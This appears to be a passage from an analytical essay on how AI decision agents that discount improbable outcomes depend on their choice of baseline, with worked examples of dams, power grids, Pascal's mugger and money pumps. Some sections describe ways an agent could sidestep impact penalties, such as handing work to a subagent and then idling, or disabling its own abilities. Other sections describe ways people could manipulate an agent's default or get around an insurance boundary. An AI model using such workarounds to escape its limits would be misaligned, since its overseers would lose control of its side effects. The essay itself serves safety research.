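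An agent with an inaction zero compares paying with what will happen if it does nothing after the stranger has spoken. By then the stranger's revenge is part of the expected course of events, so the agent treats his demand for 10 as an offer to call it off. It would classify the slave owner's proposal the same way. This is perverse as a moral judgement, but it lets the agent refuse the stranger, because the agent ignores improbable offers.

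Suppose the agent measured from what ought to happen instead. The stranger ought not to hurt anybody, so the harm he threatens would count as a loss. Refusing would score −1,000, and the agent would pay despite having correctly identified the threat. It would also inspect the dam, if the people downstream are entitled to a safe one. The moral baseline therefore gives the right answer about the dam but the wrong one about the stranger, which is the reverse of what the inaction baseline does.

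David Zimmerman proposed a baseline that leaves out the proposer's interference. If an employer stops destitute islanders from building boats and then offers them a pittance for their work, Zimmerman considers the offer coercive, because without the interference they could have reached the mainland. This baseline is a sensible test for coercion but a poor zero point for a discounter. It would set the zero at the outcome without the stranger's interference, where there is no harm, so refusing him would again be an improbable loss that the agent must count.

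The expected course of events could also be the agent's own usual practice. The handout on Nozick mentions his example of a drowning man whose rescuer wants something in return. The rescuer is making a threat if people normally save the drowning, but an offer if they normally let them drown. Suppose an agent has always inspected its dam and uses that practice as its zero. Skipping an inspection saves 10 but brings a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000,000, so skipping scores −90 and the agent inspects. If the agent has never paid strangers, its zero is refusing to pay, and it ignores the improbable benefit of paying.

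This zero separates the dam from the stranger, but only by precedent. The agent would ignore any new safety measure against an improbable disaster until someone had made it routine. And if it already paid the stranger every week, it would count stopping as an improbable loss of a billion. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026) summarises Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick that such a baseline is unstable. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than usual, but he is only making them a poorer offer.

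All these baselines describe the situation of the person receiving the proposal. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls such accounts "coercee-focused" and contrasts them with accounts that focus on the coercer. But Nozick also said that someone who makes a threat decides to cause the harm partly to make disobedience less attractive, whereas someone who merely gives a warning has no such reason. An agent could use this difference as a separate test, measuring from the initial state so that it inspects the dam, but ignoring improbable harms that somebody would cause in order to influence it.

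There is a good practical reason for such an exception. As one reader of Yudkowsky's post remarked, once people know that someone takes these threats seriously, anybody can control that person by mentioning a big enough number. Refusing threats discourages people from making them, but neglecting a dam doesn't make storms less likely. However, strangers can get around the exception by lying about their role. Instead of threatening to set off a bomb, a stranger can say that he has found one and will disarm it for 10.

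### Answering only for what the agent causes

One could also defend the inaction zero by saying that the agent causes neither the flood nor the stranger's revenge. In the comments on the post about baselines, a reader asked Vika whether impact measures distinguish killing someone by doing nothing from not saving them. Vika compared doing nothing to never being deployed. If someone dies while the agent is undeployed, the agent isn't responsible, and the death isn't part of its impact.

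Moral philosophers have tried very similar tests for distinguishing doing harm from merely allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes one proposal in which you did the harm if it would not have happened had you never existed. This is close to the baseline of an AI that never turns on. Alan Donagan asked instead what would have happened if you had abstained from intervening at the relevant moment, which is close to the null action.

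Both tests misclassify some cases. Suppose a new king refuses to feed his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. If the king had never existed, his brother would have had the throne and enough to eat. The first test therefore classifies this as killing, although the king only let his brother die. An agent in charge of a dam may be in the king's position, because it has probably replaced an engineer who would have done the inspections. If the agent neglects them, the outcome is worse than if nobody had installed it, but no worse than if it sat idle.

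The opposite mistake occurs when someone else would have done the harm anyway. If a Gestapo officer tortures a prisoner to death, and a colleague would have done the same if the officer had stayed home, both tests imply that the officer merely allowed the death. By the same reasoning, an agent with an inaction zero would count flooding a town as no loss if another operator was about to open the gates.

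Some critics suspect that the distinction between gains and losses comes from the way people describe outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. 72% chose the certain option over a gamble when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22% did when it was described as 400 people dying. People evidently care more about losses than about missed gains, and the wording affects which one they take an outcome to be.

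Frances Kamm argues that the distinction still holds. Suppose you are driving five people to hospital for an anti-venom they need, and the only way to arrive in time is to run over someone lying in the road. All six stand to lose their lives, yet it still seems wrong to kill the one. Kamm also holds that the right baseline is normally what would happen if the agent did not intervene, regardless of how the choice is worded. If so, there is a respectable reason to set the zero point at inaction, and it does not apply to the initial state.

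Even so, the distinction doesn't justify an asymmetric discounter in ignoring harm it could prevent merely because the chance of preventing it is below 1 in 1,000. Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn held that people's rights against interference are stronger than their rights to aid, so doing harm takes more justification than allowing it. This could support giving extra weight to harm that the agent causes, but preventable harm would still have some weight. Parents who let their children go hungry are only allowing harm, yet people rightly condemn them. Foot also pointed out that an actor who doesn't turn up spoils the performance rather than allowing something else to spoil it. An agent whose job is to look after a dam seems more like the actor than like a passer-by.

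Jonathan Bennett's objection applies almost word for word to the comparison with an agent that is never deployed. He thought that only confusion could make a death that happens when you don't exist seem like one you could have prevented and chose not to, because only the second is a consequence of how you used your ability to act.

There may be less reason to excuse a machine than a person for allowing harm. Quinn, and later Fiona Woollard, defended the permission to allow harm partly by arguing that people's bodies and belongings would not be theirs if others in need could always claim them. A program that runs a dam has no obvious claim of this sort. Kamm argues in a discussion of self-driving cars that reasons against doing harm that come from the victim's moral status apply to machines as much as to people, but reasons that come from the agent's own point of view may not apply to a machine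 without experiences.

Vika's answer works better for the impact measures it addressed, because the task reward can still give the agent a reason to inspect the dam. An asymmetric discounter that ignores the flood has no other reason to inspect the dam.

### Engines that almost never fail

Most safety engineering prevents things that were very unlikely to happen. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, so the chance of a failure on a typical flight is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Airliners still have more than one engine. Before each flight, pilots decide what they will do if an engine stops during take-off, and they practise it in simulators. A pilot who skipped this planning and then lost an engine might well manage anyway, so any single precaution saves very few flights. An agent with an inaction zero and a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would cancel each precaution as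 a waste of time.

The agent might keep safety checks if it planned for many flights at once. Suppose a check lowers the score by 0.1 and prevents a crash, worth −1,000,000, on 1 flight in a million. The check's expected benefit is 1 per flight, but an agent that decides flight by flight will never do it. For a batch of 1,000 flights, the chance of preventing at least one crash is still just under the threshold, so doing the checks scores −100. For 1,001 flights, the chance is just over the threshold, and the score jumps to about +900. An airline's maintenance shouldn't depend on whether the agent plans for 1,000 flights or 1,001.

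Planning in batches does at least treat engine failures differently from a stranger's threats. Engine failures are largely independent, so the chance of at least one grows with the number of flights. A thousand threats from the same stranger all depend on whether he has the powers he claims, so the chance that any of them is genuine remains 1 in a million. But batching doesn't help an agent that has only a single decision to make about a single dam.

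The quality of the evidence distinguishes them more directly. Hiller and Hasan argue that the threat, or promise, is itself evidence against the mugger, because a being with such powers would have little need for anyone's money. Suppose 1 stranger in a million has the powers, and 1 in a million of those would threaten somebody for 10, compared with 1 in 1,000 ordinary strangers. After hearing the threat, the agent should lower the probability that the stranger has the powers from 1 in a million to about 1 in a billion. The expected loss from refusing is then 1 rather than 1,000, and even an expected utility maximiser keeps the 10. The stranger could respond by threatening a loss a hundred times as large, and the maximiser would then pay unless it found the larger threat much less believable.

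For this reason Hiller and Hasan rely mainly on cancellation. They allow Pascal to disregard the mugger's promise because keeping the wallet seems just as likely to bring an equally good reward, not because the probability is small. Ordinary dangers don't cancel like this. A mugger might knock Pascal out at any of countless moments. An attack at any given moment is very improbable, but stepping away reduces the danger at all of them and creates no matching danger. Similarly, there's no reason to think that dam inspections cause as many floods as they prevent.

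The two sides have to cancel almost exactly, though. When the loss is 1,000,000,000 and the price is 10, paying is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of harm by more than 1 in 100 million. Yudkowsky worried that some tiny difference would always remain and would dominate the AI's decision. One reason to expect a difference, suggested by one of his readers, is that people keep their word more often than chance would dictate. Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal has no grounds for thinking either side is greater overall. That seems reasonable for a person in an alley, but it's harder to build into a program that must assign a number to each side.

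The economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the probability of a threat in proportion to the number of claimed victims. Very few people are ever in a position to decide the fate of 20 quadrillion others, so a stranger's claim that you are should get a probability of roughly 1 in 20 quadrillion. The expected harm then stays small however many victims he names. But *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the same rule would apply to climate change. A solution would affect everyone who lives over the coming centuries, so we would have to start by assuming that humanity's chance of being able to do anything about it is perhaps 1 in hundreds of billions.

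Chappell's distinction between known chances and guesses avoids that problem where good records exist. An agent with an inaction zero that applied its threshold only to guesses, and not to probabilities based on the history of many similar dams, would inspect the dam and refuse the stranger. If its zero were the initial state, it would still pay him, because it would count improbable losses in full even when their probabilities were guesses. Even with an inaction zero, the agent would treat the probability of a first accident in a new type of reactor as a guess, and it would have records to use instead only after some accidents had happened.

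## Does moving the zero at every step help?

Stepwise inaction resets the zero before each decision to whatever would follow if the agent now did nothing. Anything the agent has already achieved becomes part of the zero, so losing it would count as a loss. Even under the state rule, an asymmetric discounter now refuses the shortcut that might wipe out past benefits. It also stops abandoning its own long shots. A project it launched last year continues by default, so cancelling it would remove a small chance of success, and the agent counts that loss in full, as it would for a stranger's project.

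The swindler with the false accusation fails too. Even if the accusation were true, the disaster would already be part of the zero, so the offer to fix it would be only an improbable gain. The agent can refuse without knowing its own history. Vika listed a similar advantage of the stepwise baseline for impact measures, which is that a program can compute it from the previous state without knowing how the agent got there.

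But the agent also ignores real repairs. If it has ruined a river, it won't give up 10 units for a 1 in 10,000 chance of restoring it, though it would if the zero were plain inaction.

When the zero moves at every step, delayed harm is less of a problem for an asymmetric discounter than it was for impact measures. Suppose an agent has opened the front door, and a vase inside may break if the door stays open. Impact measures gave the agent no reason to close the door. An asymmetric discounter counts saving the vase as a gain, so it closes the door if the chance of a breakage is at least 1 in 1,000. If the chance is lower, it leaves the door open, however valuable the things inside are.

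### The winding road

In 2019 Krakovna and colleagues described a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. An agent with a stepwise baseline could spill coffee in the car without penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Vika added that the agent may also receive a penalty at every bend for turning the wheel, because each turn prevents the default crash.

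Neither fault affects an asymmetric discounter. Turning the wheel is an enormous gain, and arriving with clean seats is a slightly larger gain than arriving with stained ones. But the zero is now so low that even a crash may not count as a loss.

Suppose doing nothing means a certain crash, worth −1,000,000. Driving slowly is worth −1. Driving fast is worth 0 if there is no crash, but it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of the same crash.

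| Option | Gain over doing nothing | Cumulative rule | State rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 999,999 for certain | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| Fast | 1,000,000, or 0 if the car crashes | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The agent accepts the risk of a crash only under the state rule, as with the car taken over from a human driver. The state rule ignores an improbable crash if it is no worse than the outcome of doing nothing. The winding road example is therefore a serious objection to the state rule but not to the cumulative rule.

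The agent must also predict what it will do after the bend. If it assumed it would then do nothing, as in an inaction rollout, steering would seem only to delay the crash until the next bend and might not seem worth the effort.

### One day or thirty years

Suppose a dam has a 1 in a million chance of failing each day, and a flood would again be worth −1,000,000. A daily inspection lowers utility by 0.1 and removes that day's risk. The expected benefit is 1 a day, so an expected utility maximiser inspects. With stepwise inaction as the zero, the averted flood is an improbable gain and is ignored, so inspecting scores about −0.1 each day.

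Thirty years is 10,957 days. The chance of at least one failure in that time is

1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁹⁵⁷ ≈ 1.1%

which is well above the threshold of 1 in 1,000. A policy of inspecting every day costs about 1,100 and prevents an expected loss of about 10,900, so it scores about +9,800. The agent approves of the policy but rejects every inspection in it.

The policy has to cover 1,001 days, or about two years and nine months, for the averted flood to count. An agent with a two-year contract would plan no inspections, while one with a three-year contract would plan to inspect daily. But if the second agent kept reconsidering, it would stop with 1,000 days left, because the remaining inspections would then fall below the threshold.

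If the agent can foresee this, it never starts. With 1,001 days left, it knows it will stop tomorrow, so today's inspection would prevent only a 1-in-a-million risk, and it skips today's inspection too. The same reasoning applies a day earlier, and so on back to the first day.

In *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), Yoaav Isaacs raised a problem for discounters who make one choice after another. Kosonen reports that Nicholas Smith (2016), and later Monton, replied that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. On this view, the agent should ask whether to inspect the dam regularly rather than whether to inspect it today.

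Under this reply, the agent inspects the dam, but only if the group of similar choices is large enough. With a hundred such dams, the combined probability reaches the threshold in eleven days, so the decision could depend on whether one agent looks after all of them or each has its own. Grouping can also help swindlers. If an agent expects to meet 10,000 strangers, each with an independent 1-in-a-million chance of being able to keep an extravagant promise, there is a 1% chance that at least one can. The agent would then count the prize when evaluating a policy of paying them all.

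Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that, over a large series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer us always to choose the option with the highest expected value. If we should judge each choice as part of the whole series, there may be little reason to discount improbable outcomes at all.

That argument is stronger for dams than for Pascal's mugger. Kosonen points out that maximising expected value is the best long-run policy only if the right sorts of gamble come up. If the odds are long enough, maximising will almost certainly turn out worse. Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of telling the truth. Even if he met a million such muggers a day for thirty years, and their promises were independent, the chance that any of them was telling the truth would be about 1 in a million.

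Judging steps separately can also lead an agent to pursue the long shots it is supposed to ignore. Kosonen calls one example Discounter's Ruin. The agent ignores probabilities below a threshold just under 1 in 100, and it can take a 1 in 100 chance of $10, losing a cent otherwise. If it wins, it can stake the $10 on a 1 in 100 chance of $10,000. If it wins again, it can stake the $10,000 on a 1 in 100 chance of $10,000,000, and so on.

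Each chance is just large enough to count, so the agent accepts every offer. But the first three offers together give it only a 1-in-a-million chance of $10,000,000. An asymmetric discounter that considered them as a package would ignore that prize, count the losses, and value the package at about −$1.10. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton complains that maximisers will "needlessly end up (with high probability) poor and on death's door". A discounter that takes these offers one at a time will also almost certainly lose money, though usually only one cent.

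### Changing its mind on the way

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it prefers one plan in advance and another when the time comes, even though nothing unexpected has happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* warns that some preferences can lead a person to make a series of decisions that serves their ongoing concerns very badly. The daily inspections are an example. The threshold causes the inconsistency in that case, and moving the zero adds a second one.

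In Vika's red-light example, an accelerating car will hit a pedestrian unless the agent brakes. An asymmetric discounter brakes, because saving the pedestrian is a certain gain. But suppose the agent is considering a trip worth 50 that passes a parked van. There is a 1 in 2,000 chance that a child will run out from behind the van, and hitting the child would be worth −1,000,000. Slowing down removes the risk but reduces the trip's value by 1.

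| Time of decision | Zero | Slow down | Keep speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before leaving | Staying at home | +49 | about −450 |
| Approaching the van | Keeping speed | about −1 | 0 |

Before it leaves, the agent wants to slow down at the van, because hitting the child would be a loss compared with staying at home. Once it is moving, the risk of a collision is part of the default outcome. Preventing the collision then counts as an improbable gain, which the agent ignores, so it keeps its speed. An agent that foresees this will stay at home, or pay up to 49 for a device that forces it to slow down.

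If staying at home remained the zero for the whole trip, the agent would slow down as planned. Plain inaction since the start of the trip is therefore a better zero here than stepwise inaction.

In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni doubts that rationality requires agents to be consistent over time. The paper draws on Brian Hedden's time-slice rationality, the view that a person at different times is not a unified decision-maker. Even if that is right about people, someone who puts an agent in charge of a car or a dam cares how the whole trip or the whole thirty years turns out.

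Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, commented on Vika's post that the stepwise inaction penalty is time-inconsistent. Suppose a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button, and the attainable utility measure penalises it for changing how soon it could reach a red button to the south. If the robot first temporarily disables its ability to move south, it can walk to the blue button without changing how soon it could reach the red one. It may therefore accept a small penalty for disabling that ability, even though it never intended to go south.

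The same trick can work with the initial-state and plain inaction baselines, because the penalty depends on what the robot could do. An asymmetric discounter has no such penalty, so it has no reason to disable itself in this way. Its inconsistency at the van comes instead from combining a moving zero with a threshold.

### Handing the job to a helper

*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes another way around the stepwise baseline. The agent builds a subagent and then does nothing itself. The actual world now always matches the world in which the first agent did nothing at the latest step, so the penalty disappears while the subagent pursues the reward without restriction. Vika replied that inaction rollouts would usually penalise creating the subagent, because they include what it goes on to do. Someone objected in another comment that this single penalty might still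 be smaller than the penalties for doing the work directly.

When an asymmetric discounter decides whether to build a subagent, it counts any harm the subagent might do, however improbable. But suppose the agent later learns that its subagent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000, and that switching it off would cost 1. If the zero moves at every step, the subagent now keeps running by default. Switching it off therefore counts as an improbable gain, which the agent ignores, so it leaves the subagent on. With plain inaction as the zero, the subagent would not exist in the comparison world, and leaving it on would score −500, before counting any good it does.

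Delegation can also help the agent keep to a long plan. Buying a machine that inspects the dam every day for thirty years takes only one decision, and the flood it might prevent has a 1.1% chance of happening in that time. The agent would therefore pay up to about 10,900 for the machine, although it would never carry out an inspection itself.

### Paying for what it already has

A fixed zero doesn't remove every inconsistency, because probabilities also change as events unfold. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows how someone could exploit this with a money pump, a series of trades that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free.

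Here is a version for an agent that ignores only improbable gains, with a threshold of 0.02 and a fixed zero of having nothing. Option A gives nothing. Option B gives an even chance of +1,000,000 or −1. Option C gives −1 for certain. The agent prefers B to A, because B is worth about 500,000. But its preference reverses when each is only a 2% possibility:

| Ticket | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
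| 2% chance of A, otherwise C | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.98 |
| 2% chance of B, otherwise C | +1,000,000, ignored | −1 | −1 | −0.99 |

Suppose the agent holds the ticket for A. If the draw gives it A, a trader will offer to exchange A for B, and the agent knows it will accept. Keeping the ticket therefore amounts to holding the ticket for B, which scores −0.99. Before the draw, the trader offers to cancel the later exchange for a fee of 0.005. After the fee, the ticket for A scores −0.985, so the agent pays. It could have kept the ticket for A for free by refusing both offers.

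The fee is small because the amounts the agent counts are small. If every amount were 1,000 times as large, the agent would pay 5. Moving the zero at every step does not prevent the payment either. If the zero is the outcome of keeping the ticket and doing nothing afterwards, paying scores −0.005, while refusing scores −0.01 because the agent will take B if it can.

Before the draw, the same agent would also pay not to be told the result, even if the information were free. It would keep A if it had to decide about the exchange without knowing the result, but it would switch to B if it knew that it had drawn A.

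One could object that the agent hasn't paid for something it could have kept, because its preferences meant it was always going to switch from A to B. Kosonen replies that we are evaluating the preferences themselves, and that an agent with different preferences would have kept the ticket without paying.

Kosonen is less worried about another trap, which exploits the threshold directly. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a 0.000999 chance of gaining 1,000,000 is worth nothing to the agent, while a 0.001 chance is worth 1,000. The agent would therefore pay nearly 1,000 for an increase in probability worth only 1 in expectation, though it would at least get something for its money. Monton discusses giving reduced weight to probabilities just above the threshold. This would lower the price the agent would pay, but a seller could make up for it by offering a larger prize.

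Barrett answers in *In Defence of Moderation* that some arguments of this kind work only against some versions of discounting, while the more general ones also cause trouble for people who accept tiny chances of enormous gains. Kosonen agrees that agents with unbounded utilities can also face money pumps, because they violate versions of independence that involve infinitely many possibilities. This problem makes the standard alternative less attractive, but it doesn't stop the trader with the two tickets.

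### Would sticking to a plan help?

An agent could avoid the fee by ignoring its future choices. It would assume that it was keeping the ticket for A, decline to pay, and switch to B later if it drew A. Kosonen shows that this policy, called myopic choice, fails when the trades come in a different order. Suppose the agent starts with the ticket for B and pays 0.005 to exchange it for the ticket for A. If it then draws A, it accepts a free exchange for B, so it has paid 0.005 to end up with what it had at the start.

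Kosonen also considers a rule against paying for any plan that the agent could keep for free. The trader can get around it by first giving the agent the ticket for B and then offering two ways to buy the ticket for A. One costs 0.002 and allows the later exchange, and the other costs 0.004 and rules it out. The agent knows it would make the exchange, so it buys the more expensive version. A stricter rule against paying more than necessary prevents this, but the trader can then change the odds slightly so that the two plans are no longer identical.

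Resolute choice is more promising. A resolute agent makes a plan and keeps to it unless something unexpected happens. It can plan to keep A, refuse to pay the fee, and turn down B if the trader offers it. Turning down B means giving up an even chance of gaining 1,000,000 to avoid an even chance of losing 1, because of a plan the agent made when the million was only a 1% possibility. Kosonen thinks a discounter might accept that.

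Her main objection concerns losses. A discounter that ignores improbable losses as well as improbable gains might plan to accept a small chance of a terrible outcome for a tiny benefit. If it kept to the plan after the chance had risen to 49%, its choice would be one that no reasonable theory recommends. An asymmetric discounter seems to escape this objection, because it would count the terrible outcome in full from the start.

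But with inaction as the zero, a disaster that the agent could prevent isn't a loss, and preventing it counts as a gain. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the agent will be put in charge of a damaged dam, which has an even chance of bursting unless the agent spends 1 on repairs. Before the assignment, the repairs have only a 1% chance of preventing a flood. That is below the threshold of 0.02, so the agent plans not to make them. If the agent is then put in charge of the dam and is resolute, it follows that plan and leaves the dam unrepaired. An agent that reconsidered after the assignment would make the repairs.

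If the agent used the initial state as its zero, it would count the flood in full before the assignment. Planning to leave a damaged dam alone would score −10,000, while planning to repair it would score −0.02. The agent would therefore plan repairs from the start, and keeping to that plan would do no harm.

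## What counts as doing nothing, and who decides?

Doing nothing about a dam is easy to picture, since it means not inspecting it. But a system that is already running can do nothing in several ways, and these give different zero points.

Krakovna and colleagues assume a no-op action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step, and their inaction baseline repeats it at every step. Armstrong and Levinstein instead imagine a world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. Lindner and colleagues note that the two differ slightly, because an agent can affect its surroundings just by being there. A programmer might treat an empty output as the null action. Doing nothing could also mean leaving things on their current course. In an example where an AI assistant manages a woman's $80 investment, Richens and colleagues measure harm against what would happen if the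 assistant left the investment alone.

### Four defaults for one power grid

Suppose an agent controls a regional electricity grid. It can take two precautions, rerouting power away from an overheating line and keeping a reserve power station running. Each reduces utility by 10 and removes a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of a blackout worth −1,000,000. An expected utility maximiser would take both, since each prevents an expected loss of 100. The agent controlling the grid, however, ignores gains with a probability below 1 in 1,000.

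Human operators ran the grid before the company installed the agent. They rerouted power on hot days but never kept a reserve, and they have since moved to other jobs. The agent's current schedule keeps the reserve station running but doesn't include rerouting. If somebody switches the agent off, no alarm sounds, and the reserve station soon shuts down for lack of instructions. If the agent returns an empty output, the control software treats this as a fault and calls an engineer, who would take both precautions.

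| Meaning of doing nothing | Rerouting in the default? | Reserve in the default? | Improbable gains the agent ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever deployed the agent | Yes | No | Those from the reserve |
| The agent is off at every step | No | No | Both |
| The agent returns an empty output | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| The current schedule continues | No | Yes | Those from rerouting |

If the default leaves out a precaution, taking it scores about −10, because the agent ignores the improbable gain of averting a blackout. If the default includes the precaution, dropping it scores about −90, because the agent saves 10 but counts the improbable loss it brings back. The agent therefore takes only the precautions that the default includes, so whoever defines doing nothing in effect decides how the agent guards against improbable accidents.

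The zero would be different again if the agent were off for only one five-minute step. The reserve station would keep running, but whether anyone rerouted the power would depend on the agent's decision at the next step.

The definitions also lead to different responses to threats. Suppose the stranger demands 10 and threatens an improbable loss of 1,000,000,000. If doing nothing means a no-op after he has spoken, his revenge is part of the default and the agent refuses. If it means the agent was never deployed, he might have had nobody to threaten, so refusing adds an improbable loss that the agent must count. Refusing therefore scores −1,000, and the agent pays.

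### Defaults that are nearly safe

Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline should represent a safe policy, one that harms neither the system nor its environment. A cleaning robot can usually stand still. But doing nothing can be disastrous when a system needs continuous control, like the car on the winding road. Experts could design a fallback policy known to be safe, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. Lindner and colleagues call safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that researchers must solve before they can use impact penalties there.

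Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a fallback of this kind for self-driving cars. When a situation needs the driver's attention, the car alerts the driver and allows 10 seconds for a response. If the driver doesn't react, the car flashes its emergency lights, slows down and eventually stops. If a stopped car is the zero point, hitting the child behind the parked van would be a loss, so an asymmetric discounter would slow down. But the fallback is only useful if there is time for it, and in their main example the car will hit a stationary vehicle within 8 seconds, before the 10 seconds are up.

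For an asymmetric discounter using the cumulative rule, a default that is certain to end in disaster can be less of a problem than one that is almost always safe. The agent steers to avoid a certain crash, but ignores the benefit of preventing a 1 in 10,000 chance of one. Even the cleaning robot's default could therefore cause trouble. If the robot stands still beside a puddle, there might be a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody will slip and be badly hurt, and the robot would ignore the benefit of preventing that injury by mopping up.

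### The cost of a vague default

A vague baseline is a smaller problem for an impact penalty. Relative reachability lies between 0 and 1, so choosing the wrong baseline can change the penalty by at most its weight, β, at each step. A designer who is unsure about the baseline can lower β, but this also weakens the protection against side effects.

An asymmetric discounter has no such limit. When the price was 10 for a 1-in-a-million chance of 1,000,000,000, moving the zero from not paying to having paid gave the prize full weight and lowered the score for refusing from 0 to −990. If the person offering the prize promises a thousand times as much, the score falls to −999,990, so that person decides how much the choice of zero matters.

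Lowering the probability threshold would make the zero matter less, but it would also weaken the protection against Pascal's mugger.

Under the state rule, raising the zero point by just 1 unit would make the agent refuse the shortcut that risks everything it has achieved.

### Reactions arranged in advance

The consequences of an agent's inaction depend on how people respond to it. Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote that if the start signal failed, people would probably just try turning the AI on again, so it would soon be running anyway. They suggest adapting other methods to stop the AI from taking these later attempts into account. They also propose confining the AI to a sealed environment so that people can't see whether it is running. Any visible impact would then come from the AI's decisions, not its existence. That might work in a laboratory, but if the AI was meant to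 control the grid, people would notice that it wasn't running.

Sometimes the default is safe only because of how other people would react. When the null action is an empty output, the grid agent reroutes power and keeps the reserve running because an engineer would otherwise do both. Suppose a manager cancels the engineer's shift to save money. Nobody would now take these precautions after an empty output, so their benefits become improbable gains, which the agent ignores. The agent stops taking the precautions, and the grid loses its automatic safeguard along with its human one.

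An outsider can exploit the same weakness. Suppose a swindler persuades an accounts clerk to pay every invoice that the agent hasn't queried by noon. He then sends an invoice for 10, attached to the 1-in-a-million promise of 1,000,000,000. If the agent stays silent, the clerk pays. Querying the invoice saves 10 but gives up the improbable fortune, so it scores −990 and the agent stays silent. The swindler can do this without deceiving the agent, just by changing what happens when it does nothing.

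### Writing the default into a contract

One remedy is to agree on the default before anyone knows which choice would be convenient. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a form of insurance that puts a price on each action an agent takes in the outside world. The contract gives every such action a safe default, which is the least committing action that preserves the same intent:

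| Intended action | Safe default |
|---|---|
| Send an email | Save a draft |
| Execute a trade | Make a simulated trade |
| Pay an invoice | Draft the payment for approval |
| Delete a database table | Log the proposed deletion |

The charge for an action, called a toll, is

toll = ρ(loss if the agent acts) − ρ(loss if it takes the safe default)

where ρ is a measure of risk that ranks losses consistently over time. If the toll is negative, the agent pays nothing but gets no credit either. Before each action, the system compares a cautious upper estimate of the toll with what remains of a fixed budget. For example, let ρ be the expected loss, and suppose that sending an email has an expected loss 5 higher than saving a draft. A budget of 20 then covers four such emails. The system must block the fifth, save it as a draft or ask a person.

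The operator can't change the default after seeing the toll, since they could otherwise choose a riskier one to lower the toll on the intended action. Chen shows that splitting an action into smaller ones doesn't reduce the total toll within an agreed boundary, such as one company's payments over a set period. But an operator might get around the boundary by opening a new session, relabelling the action or using another agent. The contract needs further clauses to prevent this.

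A fixed default of this kind would stop some redescriptions for an asymmetric discounter. If the stranger asks for a payment of 10, the safe default is to draft the payment for approval. The money stays where it is unless someone approves the payment, so the agent treats the prize as an improbable gain and refuses.

But Chen's contract gives each action its own default. Suppose the stranger has already entered the agent for the payout and charged it 10, which the agent can get back by cancelling. The safe default for cancelling might be to draft a cancellation request, which leaves the entry in place. Cancelling would then give up an improbable fortune and score −990, so an agent that would have refused to enter would also refuse to cancel. To prevent this, the contract would have to treat unauthorised arrangements as if they had never been made.

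Precautions are also a problem. The safe default for rerouting power might be to propose it and wait for approval. If nobody reads the proposal in time, the line may fail, so preventing the blackout is again an improbable gain. Chen's own system doesn't have this fault, because it only limits the extra risk an agent may take. Chen says the toll is well defined only once the parties have also agreed on how to measure risk, what the agent will do next, where the insured boundary lies and which models of the world to consider.

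### A world without the agent

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines its baseline value as the expected value of not deploying the agent, starting from the world as it is when the agent becomes available. The world without the agent has its own transition probabilities, separate from those for anything the agent could do, so there is no need to choose a null action. Performance below the baseline value counts as detrimental.

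Since knocking over a vase is detrimental but hardly catastrophic, they add a second reference point, orthogonal value. This is the expected value of a simply described course of events that is unrelated to what people want. An agent's performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

The baseline, which is the value when the agent does nothing, includes everything people would go on to achieve by themselves. In one example, a person gradually moves the state of a 48-by-48 grid towards a preferred square. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the baseline comes from the good state the person has already reached, and the other 3.7 comes from improvements expected later. An agent that froze the grid in its starting state would score 4.1, 47% of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal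 value.

This definition fixes the starting date and doesn't depend on how software handles an empty output. A stranger can't move the baseline by rewording an offer to the agent. But he can still threaten to cause harm that he wouldn't have caused if the agent had never been deployed, and the agent would pay him.

The baseline value is also an average over everything the designer is uncertain about, which suits its purpose of judging an agent's overall performance. But an asymmetric discounter that measured individual outcomes against an average would undervalue a lottery ticket it already held. To use the world without the agent as its zero, it would have to compare outcomes state by state.

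### Leaving it to a person

Marklund and colleagues mention a closely related 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy. At every step, Kosoy's agent can act or delegate to a human, and the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates. An asymmetric discounter that compared outcomes with this baseline in each possible state of the world could treat the grid and the stranger differently. A careful operator who took over the grid would reroute the power, so the agent's failure to reroute it would count as a loss. A sensible operator who took over after the stranger's threat would refuse to pay, so the stranger's revenge would already be part of the baseline.

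One of the baselines in Nozick's discussion of coercion is the agent's own usual practice. It also separated these cases, but only where there was a precedent. It provides no baseline for a danger that nobody has met before, even though a person can respond sensibly to one.

Delegation still leaves the zero open to anyone who can influence the person. Suppose there is a chance q that the operator would fall for a promise of a prize G, which has a probability p of being genuine and costs c. The agent's scores are approximately

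refuse: q(c − pG)

pay: −(1 − q)c

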